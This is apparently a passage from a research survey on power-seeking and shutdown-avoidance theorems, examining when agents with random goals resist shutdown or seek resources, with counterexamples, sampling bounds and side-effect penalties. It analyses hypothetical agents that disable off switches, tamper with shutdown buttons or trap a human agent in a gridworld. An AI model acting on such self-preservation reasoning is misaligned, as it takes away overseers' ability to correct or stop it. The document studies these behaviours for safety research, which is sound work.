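A different argument, which needs no distribution over goals, starts from the observation that most nearby details make no difference to what happens far away or much later. A reviewer of the work by Turner and colleagues gave the example of a real-time strategy game. Players can build, destroy or move almost anything if they have enough time, so the long-run outcome depends on how many resources each player has and little on the exact current layout of the map. Players with very different long-term goals will therefore compete for the same few resources.

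Suppose a distant outcome depends on the present state x only through a summary g(x), such as the amount of energy available. Then an agent that cares only about the distant outcome values any two present states with the same summary equally. This holds for every utility function over distant outcomes, however complicated.

For example, suppose there are twenty batteries nearby, each either charged or empty. They have more than a million possible arrangements, but if only the total charge affects anything distant, the agent has to distinguish just 21 levels. Suppose there are also twenty possible distant outcomes, each requiring a different whole number of units of charge from 1 to 20. An agent with more charge can still choose any outcome it could have chosen with less, so no agent of this kind is worse off with more.

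The argument about levers explains which things agents would compete for, but how hard they would compete for additional charge depends on the structure of their goals. If the outcomes have independent utilities from the same continuous distribution, going from b units to b + 1 helps an agent only if the outcome this adds is better than all b outcomes it could already reach, which has probability 1/(b + 1). The second unit therefore helps half of these agents, but the twentieth helps only one in twenty. If outcomes that require more charge contain more paperclips, however, every unit helps an agent that wants paperclips.

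The argument also avoids the problem with Dreamland. Nothing the agent does in Dreamland affects anything outside it, so an agent with goals for the outside world gives up every means of pursuing them if it enters, no matter how many dream states there are.

In reply to the reviewer, Turner added that an agent cares about the summary only if it cares about distant outcomes. An agent with a constant utility function has no reason to, and under other goals, many of the differences that the levers make may not matter. An agent may also care about what is nearby. If it dislikes theft, its utility depends on how it got the batteries as well as on how much charge they hold, so two present states with the same summary are no longer equally good.

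The argument also doesn't show that agents want the same thing from a lever. If one agent wants a distant planet warmer and another wants it colder, each has a reason to control the heating and keep the other away from it. Whether the real world has only a few such levers is an empirical question, although energy, computing power and money are plausible candidates.

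## Counterexamples: when the tendency disappears or reverses

Whether random goals favour survival and resources depends on what the goals can refer to, how far ahead the agent looks and how the states of the environment connect. Changing any one of these can remove the tendency, and some changes reverse it. The smallest examples are often artificial, so their relevance depends on how closely real tasks resemble them.

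### Goals that depend on the agent's own actions

Suppose an agent has two buttons and ten steps. If it presses A on the first step, its screen goes black for good and its later presses change nothing. If it presses B, the screen keeps working, and on each of the remaining nine steps it shows 0 or 1 depending on which button the agent presses. Every distinct outcome has a utility drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

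| What the utility depends on | Outcomes after A | Outcomes after B | Probability that B is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 512 | 512/513 |
| The sequence of screens and button presses | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

With twenty steps instead of ten, the value in the middle row rises to 524,288 in 524,289, while the other two rows stay the same. Turner found the same ordering in a larger example where an agent flips the pixels of an image. Turner remarks that if random utilities can depend on every action, optimal behaviour will tend to look like random twitching.

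Utilities of this kind can also make any behaviour optimal. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, constructs such a utility for any policy by giving the agent a point whenever it does what that policy would do. For example, a robot that twitches forever is optimal if it gets a point for each twitch.

Few goals that people specify depend on the exact sequence of actions taken. A person who wants coffee, for example, doesn't care which motor commands produced it. People do care about some actions, such as lying and theft, but a goal that penalizes a few kinds of action still treats most sequences of actions alike.

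The bottom row also assumes that the agent keeps pressing buttons after its screen goes black, and that its utility depends on which ones it presses. If pressing A also ends the button presses, A leads to a single history and B is again best with probability 512/513. So goals that refer to actions remove the tendency only when they distinguish as many futures after A as after B.

### Short horizons

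Turner and colleagues note that at a discount rate of 0, an optimal policy moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. Later options then do not affect the choice.

Even an agent with a discount rate near 1 can be short-sighted for this purpose if the options are far enough away. In the fork with nine rooms and uniform rewards, if the corridor takes d steps to walk instead of one, the probability that shutdown is optimal is

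1/2 − 0.4 · γᵈ.

At γ = 0.99, this is about 10% for a corridor of one step, 14% for ten steps, 35% for a hundred and nearly 50% for five hundred. It depends on how long the agent's horizon is compared with the time its options take to pay off.

A commenter on Turner's work described a similar effect in computer chess. Someone made a chess program score positions at random and had versions with different search depths play each other. The versions that searched deeper consistently won, apparently because they chose moves that left their own pieces more mobile. Such moves lead to more possible positions, so at least one is more likely to have a very high random score. This preference disappears when the program looks only one move ahead, because it then compares single positions.

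Many real tasks have short horizons. A program whose score depends only on its next answer gains nothing from running after that answer. But a short horizon removes only the reasons for survival that come from later options. A greedy agent still avoids shutdown if the reward right after shutdown is very low.

### Running costs

If shutdown's reward is fixed at 0 and all the rooms have negative rewards, shutdown is optimal in the fork. More generally, in any environment where every state except shutdown has a negative reward, the agent does best to shut down immediately, whatever its discount rate, because every step in operation lowers its total reward.

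When the agent also earns rewards, only a high penalty for running produces this result. Suppose each of nine rooms gives a reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent incurs a penalty of c per step in every room. A far-sighted agent shuts down only if all nine rewards are below c, which has probability c⁹. That probability is 1 in 512 when c is 0.5, but 39% at 0.9 and 63% at 0.95. Adding rooms makes it more likely that at least one reward exceeds the penalty.

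Designers of maze tasks often subtract a point for every step so that the agent finishes quickly. Suppose the exit is twenty steps away, an off switch is one step away, and both end the run. The agent loses 20 points by walking to the exit and only 1 by switching itself off, so the exit is the better choice only if reaching it earns a bonus of more than 19 points.

The counting theorems are consistent with this, because they swap shutdown's reward with those of other states, while here shutdown's reward is fixed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that depends on a similar swap, between shutdown and a state the agent can keep returning to. A known reward for shutdown would rule out that swap too.

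When shutdown's reward is fixed, an agent's behavior can depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to the reward of every state, including shutdown, never changes what a far-sighted agent does in an endless task, but adding 1 to every state except shutdown can make an agent that would have switched itself off resist shutdown instead. Knowing that rewards are "random" is therefore not enough to tell whether agents will tend to resist shutdown without also knowing where zero lies.

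Real machines have running costs, but people usually run them because the work is worth more than the electricity. The tendency is therefore most likely to reverse when the useful work runs out.

### Finished tasks and aversion to power

Suppose a robot gets one point for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing afterwards. Until it delivers the coffee, shutdown would prevent it from earning the point. After that, all futures are equally good, so adding even a small penalty for staying on would give it a reason to switch itself off.

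Whether the tendency disappears depends heavily on the exact goal. If the robot gets its point for the cup being on the desk at midnight, it may have a reason to stay and guard it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody takes an unguarded cup. A robot that could prevent this would stand guard as long as doing so reduced its reward by less than 0.01 points. Many ordinary tasks look finished to the person who set them, but the agent still has a reason to protect the result if its goal is about a lasting state of the world.

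An agent might also dislike gaining power. When taking control is certain to work and offers a thousand lasting outcomes instead of ten, about 99% of agents with independent uniform utilities take control. If taking control also lowers the agent's utility by 0.05, the share falls to 59%, and with a reduction of 0.1 it falls to 34%.

But this assumes we know the agent has the aversion, and Tarsney treats an attraction to power as equally likely. If half the agents have an aversion worth 0.1 and half have an equally strong attraction, about 67% take control, so the tendency is weaker than before but hasn't reversed.

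Thorstad similarly argues that, for an agent with several goals, staying in operation may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Its usefulness for a single goal therefore doesn't determine what the agent will do. This seems right, and it describes people well. Whether it describes an AI system depends on which goals the system has and how much weight it gives each, which we can't learn by sampling goals at random.

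### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about shutdown that doesn't count goals at all. As Thorstad presents it, somebody will press a shutdown button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can instead lower this probability to f or raise it to h. For an expected utility maximizer, if U is the value of staying on and P the value of shutting down, lowering the probability gains the agent

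(g − f) · (U − P).

This is positive whenever U exceeds P, even slightly, so an agent that prefers to stay on interferes with the button. An agent that prefers to shut down tries to press the button or get somebody else to press it. Thornley's proof uses weaker assumptions than expected utility theory, but one of them is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent whose goals refer to its own actions can break that assumption.

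Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A shutdown request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong. Suppose the agent expects 10 more units of utility from continuing than from stopping, and that a catastrophe would reduce its utility by 10,000. If the request raises the agent's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000, the agent has sufficient reason to stop. Thorstad adds that an agent that respects people's preferences may also care about disobeying the request itself.

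The objection works only for agents that share enough of our view of what a catastrophe is. If an agent's utilities are random, an outcome that people consider catastrophic is as likely to rank high as low, and people's alarm is no reason for the agent to stop. So the objection restricts Thornley's theorem to agents that are indifferent to people or confused about them, and Thorstad is right that someone then has to argue that AI systems will be like that.

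Thornley's own proposal drops a different assumption, that the agent has a preference between any two futures of different lengths. Under "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), an agent can prefer three coins to two if it runs for five steps either way, but it has no preference between a run of two steps and a run of five. The theorem then no longer implies that the agent will interfere with the button.

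A lack of preference is different from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run with three would prefer the long run if we added a fourth coin to it. A POST agent would still have no preference. A reward function of the usual kind can't produce this pattern, because it gives every run a number and so ranks them all. So no distribution over such functions includes POST agents.

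Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grids without favoring any run length. The agents could press a button to make a run longer. The researchers measured "neutrality", which is highest when an agent is equally likely to end up with each available run length, and "usefulness", the share of available coins an agent collects in a run of a given length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

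Thorstad argues that a neutral agent gives up a lot. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or n coins in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets n coins. A neutral agent takes each run half the time and gets (n + 1)/2 on average, which is 1.5 coins when n is 2 and 50.5 when n is 100. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with agents whose runs are equally long. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

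Neutrality about when shutdown happens is a real drawback in any job where more time means more work done. Half the time, the neutral agent in the grid presses the button that delays shutdown, but it has no reason to give up coins for a longer run. This could be valuable, since an agent that won't make sacrifices to avoid shutdown is unlikely to go to great lengths to prevent it.

### Powerful positions that most agents leave

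Suppose an agent stands in a lobby with nine doors. It can stay in the lobby or enter any room, but it can never leave a room once inside. With independent uniform rewards, a far-sighted agent has a POWER of 10/11 in the lobby, where it can still choose among ten places, and only 1/2 in any room. Yet nine out of ten agents leave the lobby immediately, because the place with the highest reward for them is one of the rooms.

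Turner and colleagues' case, with a POWER of 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the northeast, can arise in a similar way. Going north takes the agent to state A, where it can stay or continue to a junction. Going northeast takes it straight to the junction, and from there it can settle in B or C. The agent can settle in three places from A but only two from the junction, so A has more POWER. But two-thirds of far-sighted agents like B or C best, so they go northeast because passing through A would delay them.

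We can make the gap as wide as we like. If the junction leads to 99 places instead of two, 99% of agents avoid A, even though A still has slightly more POWER than the junction.

This pattern is common in ordinary life. Savings give a person more options than a house does, but most people who save for a house eventually buy one. So we can't predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it always moves to the state with the most POWER. This pattern does little to weaken the result about shutdown, though, because an agent can't pass through shutdown to reach a better state. Turner and colleagues also show that POWER and optimality tend to agree at a fork between two separate sets of lasting outcomes, if one set contains a copy of the other.

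### Irregular chance

Irregular chance events can destroy the exact match that the counting theorems need, but sometimes the conclusion survives anyway. Suppose every attempt to enter a room fails with some probability, and that a failed attempt leads to shutdown. If x is the value of shutdown, r the value of the best room and p the chance of success, trying is better when

p · r + (1 − p) · x > x,

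which simplifies to r > x. The chance of success drops out. An agent that would otherwise shut down loses nothing by trying, so shutdown is still optimal with probability 1/(k + 1) for k rooms, even if nearly every attempt fails.

Random transitions can also reverse the tendency. Suppose each state is independently worth 1 to the agent with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If the agent stays on, every action sends it to a random one of thousands of states, so every plan is worth about 0.9. Shutdown leads to one particular state, which is worth 1 for nine out of ten agents. Those agents shut down, no matter how many plans are available if they stay on.

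Tarsney would call these agents easy to please. If only one state in ten is worth anything to an agent, the proportions reverse, and nine out of ten agents stay on. The example is realistic for an agent with little control over what happens to it. Having many plans to choose from is valuable only if they lead to noticeably different results, so a more capable agent in the same environment would have more reason to stay on.

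### Resources with a price and with rivals

Suppose a resource would let an agent reach ten outcomes in addition to the ten it can already reach. If the resource is free and utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, half of all agents benefit from it, because the best of the twenty outcomes is equally likely to be old or new.

Now suppose that trying to get the resource lowers an agent's utility by 0.01, and that the agent has n − 1 equally strong rivals, so it succeeds with probability 1/n. It tries only if the resource would add more than 0.01n to its utility. With no rivals, 45% of agents try, but only 29% do with four rivals and 16% with nine. When many agents share a subgoal, each is less likely to achieve it, which partly weakens the tendency to pursue it.

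Competition can have the opposite effect if losing is dangerous. Suppose an agent without the resource has only one possible outcome, because the winner takes everything else. The average value of losing is then 1/2, compared with 20/21 for winning. At the same cost of 0.01, trying to win the resource is worthwhile on average even against 44 rivals.

In real contests, losers keep varying amounts of what they had. An employee passed over for promotion keeps their job, while a state that loses a war may lose everything. Models that assume agents can gain resources without a contest omit both the reason to avoid one and the reason to join one in self-defence.

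### Ofer's blog and the choice of states

In some environments, the states form a tree in which every state offers the same number of moves and all paths have the same length. Any two states at the same depth then have futures of the same shape, so independent rewards give them equal POWER, and no move is more likely to be optimal than another.

Ofer, a commenter on the work of Turner and colleagues, argued that we can turn almost any environment into such a tree. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and we count the blog as part of the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states. Under independent rewards, the tendency disappears, even though nothing important about the student's situation has changed.

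Ofer thought this could happen without a blog. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, and different actions have different effects, a complete description of the world contains enough information to work out what the agent did.

Turner agreed with the mathematics but gave two replies. One is that an ordinary record stops reflecting the agent's choices when the agent is shut down. A camera goes on filming a destroyed robot, but the robot no longer affects what it films. A record removes the tendency only if the agent's choices continue to appear in it after shutdown. If they stop at shutdown, the record strengthens the tendency, because it splits the surviving agent's futures into many more states and leaves shutdown as one. In the two-button example, the probability is 1/2 if the choices continue to appear and 512/513 if they stop.

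Turner's other reply is that people's goals don't refer to the blog. If we randomly draw a reward for each original state and ignore the blog, agents with these rewards avoid shutdown exactly as often as they did before we added it. The tendency disappears only if we draw a separate reward for every combination of state and blog.

Ofer and Turner were much closer than their exchange suggests. Ofer concluded that we should weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that has them, probably with more weight on simple goals. Turner also expected realistic goals to have a lot of structure, and expected the tendency to hold for them. The example does show that independent rewards are not a neutral starting point, because they lead to different conclusions about the same physical situation depending on how we divide it into states.

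Turner later argued in *MDPs are not subjective* that we aren't free to divide an environment into states as we like. A trained agent receives observations in a particular format, such as camera images or game screens. That format and the dynamics of the task determine the states. We can't count losing to the red ghost in Pac-Man as an enormous number of states, because the game shows only one screen for it. Turner accepts that if losing did lead to that many distinguishable screens, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

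This answers part of the objection. The format limits which distinctions a reward function can make, but it doesn't determine which ones an actual goal makes. For example, a camera can distinguish far more scenes than anyone cares about.

The rule also gives an awkward result for an agent that communicates in text. Ofer's example is a chatbot salesperson whose state is everything that it and the customer have written, so the state includes a record of its actions. Ofer asked whether the state also includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, random rewards favour no message over another. If the conversation ends when the customer leaves, random rewards favour messages that keep the customer talking. The result therefore depends on a software detail that has little to do with what we want to know about the chatbot.

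### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states that replaces shutdown, relies on the same weakness. If the agent can move between any two dream states and can also stay where it is, just three of them are enough to contain a step-for-step copy of everything it could do in either room of the eight-state environment. Entering Dreamland is therefore at least as good as entering a given room for at least half of every orbit, at any discount rate.

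If defenders of the theorems accept this result, Thorstad's easy fix is to tell AI systems about Dreamland. This is harder than it sounds, because an agent in Dreamland does no more work than one that has shut down, so its designers need it to stay out until they want it to stop. A real Dreamland would also run on a computer that somebody could unplug. If there is a fixed chance at every step that the power fails for good, the agent eventually ends up switched off anyway, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward values Dreamland no more than shutdown. It would do better to secure the power supply first. The example avoids this problem by stipulating that Dreamland lasts forever and needs nothing from outside.

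Defenders who say instead that the agent would value the dream states alike can still use a counting argument, though Thorstad thinks they can't, by counting only the outcomes that the agent cares about separately. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, as shutdown did, and survival still has an advantage if the world outside contains many outcomes that matter to the agent.

This is a good reply, but it requires us to know something about the agent's goals before we count states, and we were counting states because we didn't know its goals. A defender of the theorems could avoid this circularity with Turner's rule, which uses the agent's observations instead, but can't use both rules at once. Under Turner's rule, an agent that can see how many sheep it has counted can tell the dream states apart, so each of them counts, and the agent probably enters Dreamland if Dreamland is large.

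Thorstad's example shows that a count of states can't by itself support the conclusion that shutdown avoidance is likely, though it doesn't show that shutdown avoidance is unlikely. The argument also needs a claim about which differences between states matter for a goal. That claim is easy to defend for goals about paperclips or profits, because what happens in Dreamland affects neither, but there is no obvious way to defend it for a goal we know nothing about.

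### Assumptions and repairs

| Assumption | What happens without it | What would restore the result |
|---|---|---|
| Goals don't depend on the agent's own actions | Random goals favour no action | Goals about outcomes, or actions that end at shutdown |
| The agent is far-sighted | Later options hardly affect its choice | A longer horizon, or options that pay off sooner |
| Shutdown's reward can swap with those of other states | With a known reward of 0 and running costs everywhere else, stopping is best | Work that pays more than it costs |
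| The task never ends | After finishing, the agent has no reason to stay on | A result that it needs to protect |
| The agent has no aversion to power | A modest aversion can outweigh the gain | Much better outcomes with power than without it |
| The agent can rank runs of different lengths | It has no reason to pay for a longer run | An ordinary reward function |
| Agents head for states with high POWER | Most agents may avoid them as a detour | A fork between separate sets of outcomes, one containing a copy of the other |
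| Plans have predictable results | Agents that are easy to please may prefer the certainty of shutdown | More control over what happens |
| Resources are free and uncontested | Fewer agents try to get them | Low costs, weak rivals or serious harm from losing |
| The states match the differences that goals respond to | An unread blog can remove the tendency, and Dreamland can reverse it | Evidence about what the agent's goals distinguish |

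## Numerical sampling: how many reward functions are enough

Most of the probabilities so far come from environments small enough to solve by hand. In a larger environment, we can draw reward functions at random, find the optimal policy for each and count how many avoid shutdown. A few hundred draws give a rough estimate of how common shutdown avoidance is, but it can take millions to establish that exceptions are very rare. We can't infer from either number how many AI systems people will build, which matters if a single resource-seeking system could do serious harm.

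### Estimating how common a tendency is

Let p be the share of reward functions, under some chosen distribution, that make avoiding shutdown optimal. We draw n reward functions independently and estimate p by the share of them that do so. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance of a bad estimate:

P(the estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

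To keep this chance at or below δ, we need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. An error of at most 5 percentage points then takes 738 reward functions, and an error of at most 1 point takes 18,445. Halving the error takes four times as many reward functions, but raising the confidence takes far fewer extra ones. Going from 95% to 99% at 5 points raises the number only from 738 to 1,060.

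The formula doesn't depend on the size of the environment. An environment with a million states has vastly more possible reward functions than one with ten, but 738 draws give the same guarantee for both. Similarly, a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. The formula also applies to POWER, the average of how well an agent can do from a state, because the quantity being averaged lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do.

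Hoeffding's inequality holds even in the worst case, so fewer draws usually suffice. The normal approximation that pollsters use gives about 385 draws for a margin of error of 5 percentage points and 9,604 for 1 point, and fewer still if p is close to 0 or 1. Small differences still take many draws to detect. In the eight-state environment, shutdown was optimal for 23.5% of reward functions instead of the 25% we would get by counting four equal outcomes. Under Hoeffding's inequality, we need about 35,000 draws to guarantee that we can tell these two numbers apart.

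We may also want estimates for every state at once, to map where the tendency is strong. The chance that at least one of m estimates is off is at most m times the chance for a single one, so we replace 2/δ with 2m/δ:

n ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

For a million states and an error of 5 points, this comes to about 3,500 draws, less than five times the number for one state. The same draws can be used for all the states, because solving an environment for one reward function gives the optimal value of every state.

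Most of the computation goes into solving the environment for each draw. A common method, value iteration, starts with a guess about the value of each state and repeatedly updates it from the values of the states the agent can reach next. If the guess starts at 0 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in reward per step after k sweeps through the states is at most γᵏ. Getting it below 0.01 takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, so 738 draws at γ = 0.99 need about 339,000 sweeps. That is easy for a small maze. In an environment with too many states to list, every draw needs its own training run, and an imperfect training method adds an error that more draws won't remove.

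### How many draws reveal rare exceptions

Suppose we draw n reward functions and none favours shutdown. If the true share of functions that favour shutdown is q, the chance of missing them all is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once q is above roughly 3/n. So with 95% confidence, q is at most about 3/n. For 738 draws, this upper bound is about 0.4%.

Supporting Turner and Tadepalli's one-in-a-million figure for Pac-Man by sampling would require drawing about three million reward functions and finding no exceptions. When its conditions hold, the counting theorem gives the same kind of bound without solving the game for any reward function.

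Moderately rare exceptions are also easy to miss. In the fork with nine rooms, if shutdown is worth 0 and the rooms' rewards range from −1 to 1, shutdown is optimal for 1 in 512 reward functions. A sample of 738 has a 24% chance of containing none of them, and we'd need a sample of about 1,530 for a 95% chance of containing at least one.

We can show that exceptions exist without sampling, by writing down a reward function that gives shutdown the highest reward. Sampling is useful for estimating how common exceptions are, but we learn little from it about the ones people might choose on purpose. In an environment with a million states, short programs can specify so small a fraction of the reward functions that no feasible sample would include one. The sample would therefore look the same even if all of these simple reward functions favoured shutdown.

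### At least one agent among many

A tendency can be rare among goals and still matter if people build many agents. If a share p of goals leads to resource-seeking, and k agents get their goals independently, the chance that at least one of them seeks resources is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of goals are exceptions (p = 1%), the chance that at least one agent has such a goal is 63% for a hundred agents and over 99.9% for a thousand. To keep that chance below 5% for a thousand agents, p has to be below about 1 in 19,500. Establishing that by sampling goals and finding no exceptions would take about 58,000 draws, or 58 per deployed agent. So a sample large enough to describe the typical goal can be far too small to rule out a single bad agent in a large population.

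The formula assumes independence, but AI systems trained alike aren't independent. A thousand copies of one model all have the same goal, so at p = 1% there is a 1% chance that they all seek resources and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number that seek resources is still ten, as it would be if they were independent. With ten separately trained models and a hundred copies of each, the chance that at least one copy seeks resources is about 10%.

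Separate training runs don't guarantee independence either. Developers may start from the same base model, use similar data or make the same mistake in the reward. Suppose we think a training method is equally likely to give a resource-seeking goal to 2% of systems or to none. The average is 1%, but the chance that at least one of a thousand systems trained this way has such a goal is only about 50%, because it is almost certain in the first case and impossible in the second. Shared training therefore makes it less likely than the formula implies that there will be at least one bad agent, but more likely that there will be many at once. Which effect matters more depends on whether one agent could do much damage alone.

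### More draws from the wrong distribution

All these calculations assume that we sample reward functions from the distribution we care about. If we sample from a different one, additional draws only make our estimate for that distribution more precise.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of reward functions. The reward functions that favour shutdown form one such set, so their share can differ between the sampled distribution and the true one by at most this distance. If the distance is d, our total error is at most ε + d with the chosen confidence. With d = 20 points, increasing the number of draws from 738 to 18,445 lowers this bound only from 25 points to 21.

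A simple case reaches the limit. Suppose we sample independent rewards in the fork with nine rooms and find that shutdown is optimal 10% of the time. Suppose also that nine in ten real designers choose rewards this way, but the tenth redraws until shutdown has the highest reward. Shutdown is then optimal for 0.9 · 10% + 10% = 19% of the designers' reward functions. The distance between the sampled and true distributions is 9 points, and so is the error, however many reward functions we draw.

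An estimate can still be accurate when the distance is large. The distance between independent uniform rewards and a reward of 1 in a single randomly chosen end state is 1, the maximum, because the first distribution has zero probability of producing a reward function of the second kind. But shutdown is optimal with probability 1/10 under both. When the distance is large, the bound doesn't guarantee that an estimate carries over, so we need a reason specific to the behaviour in question to assume that it does.

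If we know how the sampled distribution differs from the right one, we can correct for the difference by giving more weight to the draws that are too rare in the sample. If some reward functions need ten times their sampled weight, the sample size given by Hoeffding's inequality grows a hundredfold, to about 74,000 draws for an error of 5 percentage points. Reweighting can't correct for goals that the sampled distribution never produces. We don't know the right weights for the goals of future AI systems anyway, so sampling several plausible families and comparing the results seems more informative than sampling one family thoroughly.

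### POWER in gridworlds with one agent and two

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, report the third part of a series of experiments that calculated POWER numerically. Their environments are gridworlds, in which an agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. They draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, use value iteration to solve the environment for each reward function, and average the results.

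With one agent in a maze of 31 cells, POWER depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.01, it is highest at junctions throughout the maze. At γ = 0.99, it is highest near the centre, within seven steps of every cell. A grid of 220 cells showed the same shift towards the centre.

Such maps make the effect easy to overestimate, because their colours run from the lowest value to the highest, however close these are. The agent can undo any move in the maze, so by the bound from Turner and colleagues, the POWER of neighbouring cells differs by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Sampling can still detect such small differences if we use the same reward functions for both cells. The difference then lies between −0.01 and 0.01 for every draw, and 738 draws are enough to measure its average to within 0.001.

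In the two-agent case, Harris and Suo use one agent to represent a human and the other to represent an AI that learns much faster. The human agent finds its optimal policy for each sampled reward function while the AI moves at random. They then freeze that policy, and the AI finds its best response. A state is now a pair of positions, so the maze has 31 × 31 = 961 states. They calculate both agents' POWER at each state, then the correlation between the two across all states. A negative correlation means that states where one agent has more POWER tend to be states where the other has less.

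| Environment and rewards | Can they share a cell? | Correlation of POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid, identical rewards | Yes | 1 |
| 3 × 3 grid, independent rewards | Yes | −0.5 |
| Maze, independent rewards, γ = 0.1 | Yes | −0.54 |
| Maze, independent rewards, γ = 0.1 | No | −0.45 |
| Maze, independent rewards, γ = 0.99 | Yes | −0.32 |
| Maze, independent rewards, γ = 0.99 | No | −0.45 |

So agents with unrelated goals conflicted over positions in all of these cases. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". In one comparison at γ = 0.1, the human agent's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it had more options.

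The correlations are negative even when the agents can pass through each other, because each agent's rewards are drawn separately for every pair of positions. When the AI takes a step, the human agent faces an entirely new set of rewards, and its policy is suited to an AI that moves at random. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, agents that couldn't block each other wouldn't affect each other at all, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The negative correlations without blocking therefore come from the reward family.

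Forbidding the agents to share a cell adds a more familiar kind of conflict, because each can now block the other. Short-sighted agents both lose options when they are adjacent, so they both benefit from keeping apart, which makes the correlation less negative. A far-sighted AI, however, has the most POWER when the human agent is in a dead-end corridor and the AI is two steps from being able to block the exit. Signs of this option to trap the human agent appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

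This comes closer than the single-agent theorems to showing that an agent can gain by restricting another. But the AI's random rewards also depend on the human agent's position, so trapping the human probably helps the AI partly by giving it control over something it cares about directly. An AI that cared only about its own cell would gain less from trapping the human.

Harris and Suo also varied how closely the agents' goals match. They gave both agents the same reward function with probability β and otherwise drew the two independently, so β is the correlation between the agents' rewards. On the 3 × 3 grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER rose from −0.5 to 0 at a β of about 0.2 and reached 1 when the rewards were always identical. A β of 0.2 here means that one AI in five has exactly the human's goals and the other four have unrelated ones. The result therefore doesn't show that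 an AI needs only slightly human-like goals, because results could differ for an AI whose every goal resembles the human's a little.

The series presents these results as examples, not as a systematic study. Sampling error probably matters much less than the choice of reward family and the frozen human policy. Using Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee that 0.680 and 0.653 are in the right order requires about 12,000 reward functions, but around 300 would normally be enough if the values vary about as much as the best of four uniform draws.

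### Random rewards as a test for side effects

An agent that pursues one goal may damage things that matter for others. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use random reward functions to discourage this, in a method called attainable utility preservation. Alongside its task, the agent learns how well it could do on a set of random auxiliary rewards. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes these prospects:

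adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing)).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could get under the i-th auxiliary reward function if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally. "Nothing" is the action of standing still, and λ is the penalty's weight.

They tested the method in five small gridworlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it. In another, the agent can disable its off switch. By default, each trial used 30 auxiliary reward functions, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When they varied the number of functions, five were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that if the values of different reward functions were unrelated, finding one resembling "don't have side effects" would take an enormous number of draws.

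So few reward functions can be enough because the task is only to detect a side effect. If the side effect changes the prospects of a share q of random reward functions, the chance that at least one of n is affected is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for agents. Five functions detect the effect with 95% probability if it matters to at least 45% of reward functions, and 30 functions do so if it matters to about 10%. Five draws would be nearly useless for estimating an average, since Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees an error of at most 61 percentage points at 95% confidence. The result supports the view that some actions affect many goals at once, but it doesn't measure how many.

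In the off-switch test, the result depended on how the penalty was calculated. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch before it was shut down. With a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is only 1, so agents that compared single steps disabled the switch. Agents that looked nine steps ahead compared staying on with being off, found a large difference and left the switch alone. A variant that penalized only losses of ability also failed, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce what an agent can achieve.

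Turner and colleagues note that avoiding shutdown changes the ability to pursue almost every objective. This is true by construction in their set-up, because every auxiliary reward is positive and a shut-down agent collects nothing, which makes shutdown the worst outcome under all of them. The experiment shows that the penalty can counteract a preference for staying on, but it doesn't measure how common that preference is.

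*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns don't affect its score, and the damage the agent does to them counts as a side effect.

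A single auxiliary reward was enough here. A neural network compressed what the agent saw during 100,000 steps of random exploration into one number, which served as the reward. Across four tasks, the agent's side effects were 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of those caused by an agent trained without the penalty. On the second task, where new cells appeared at random, the penalized agent also earned 11% more reward.

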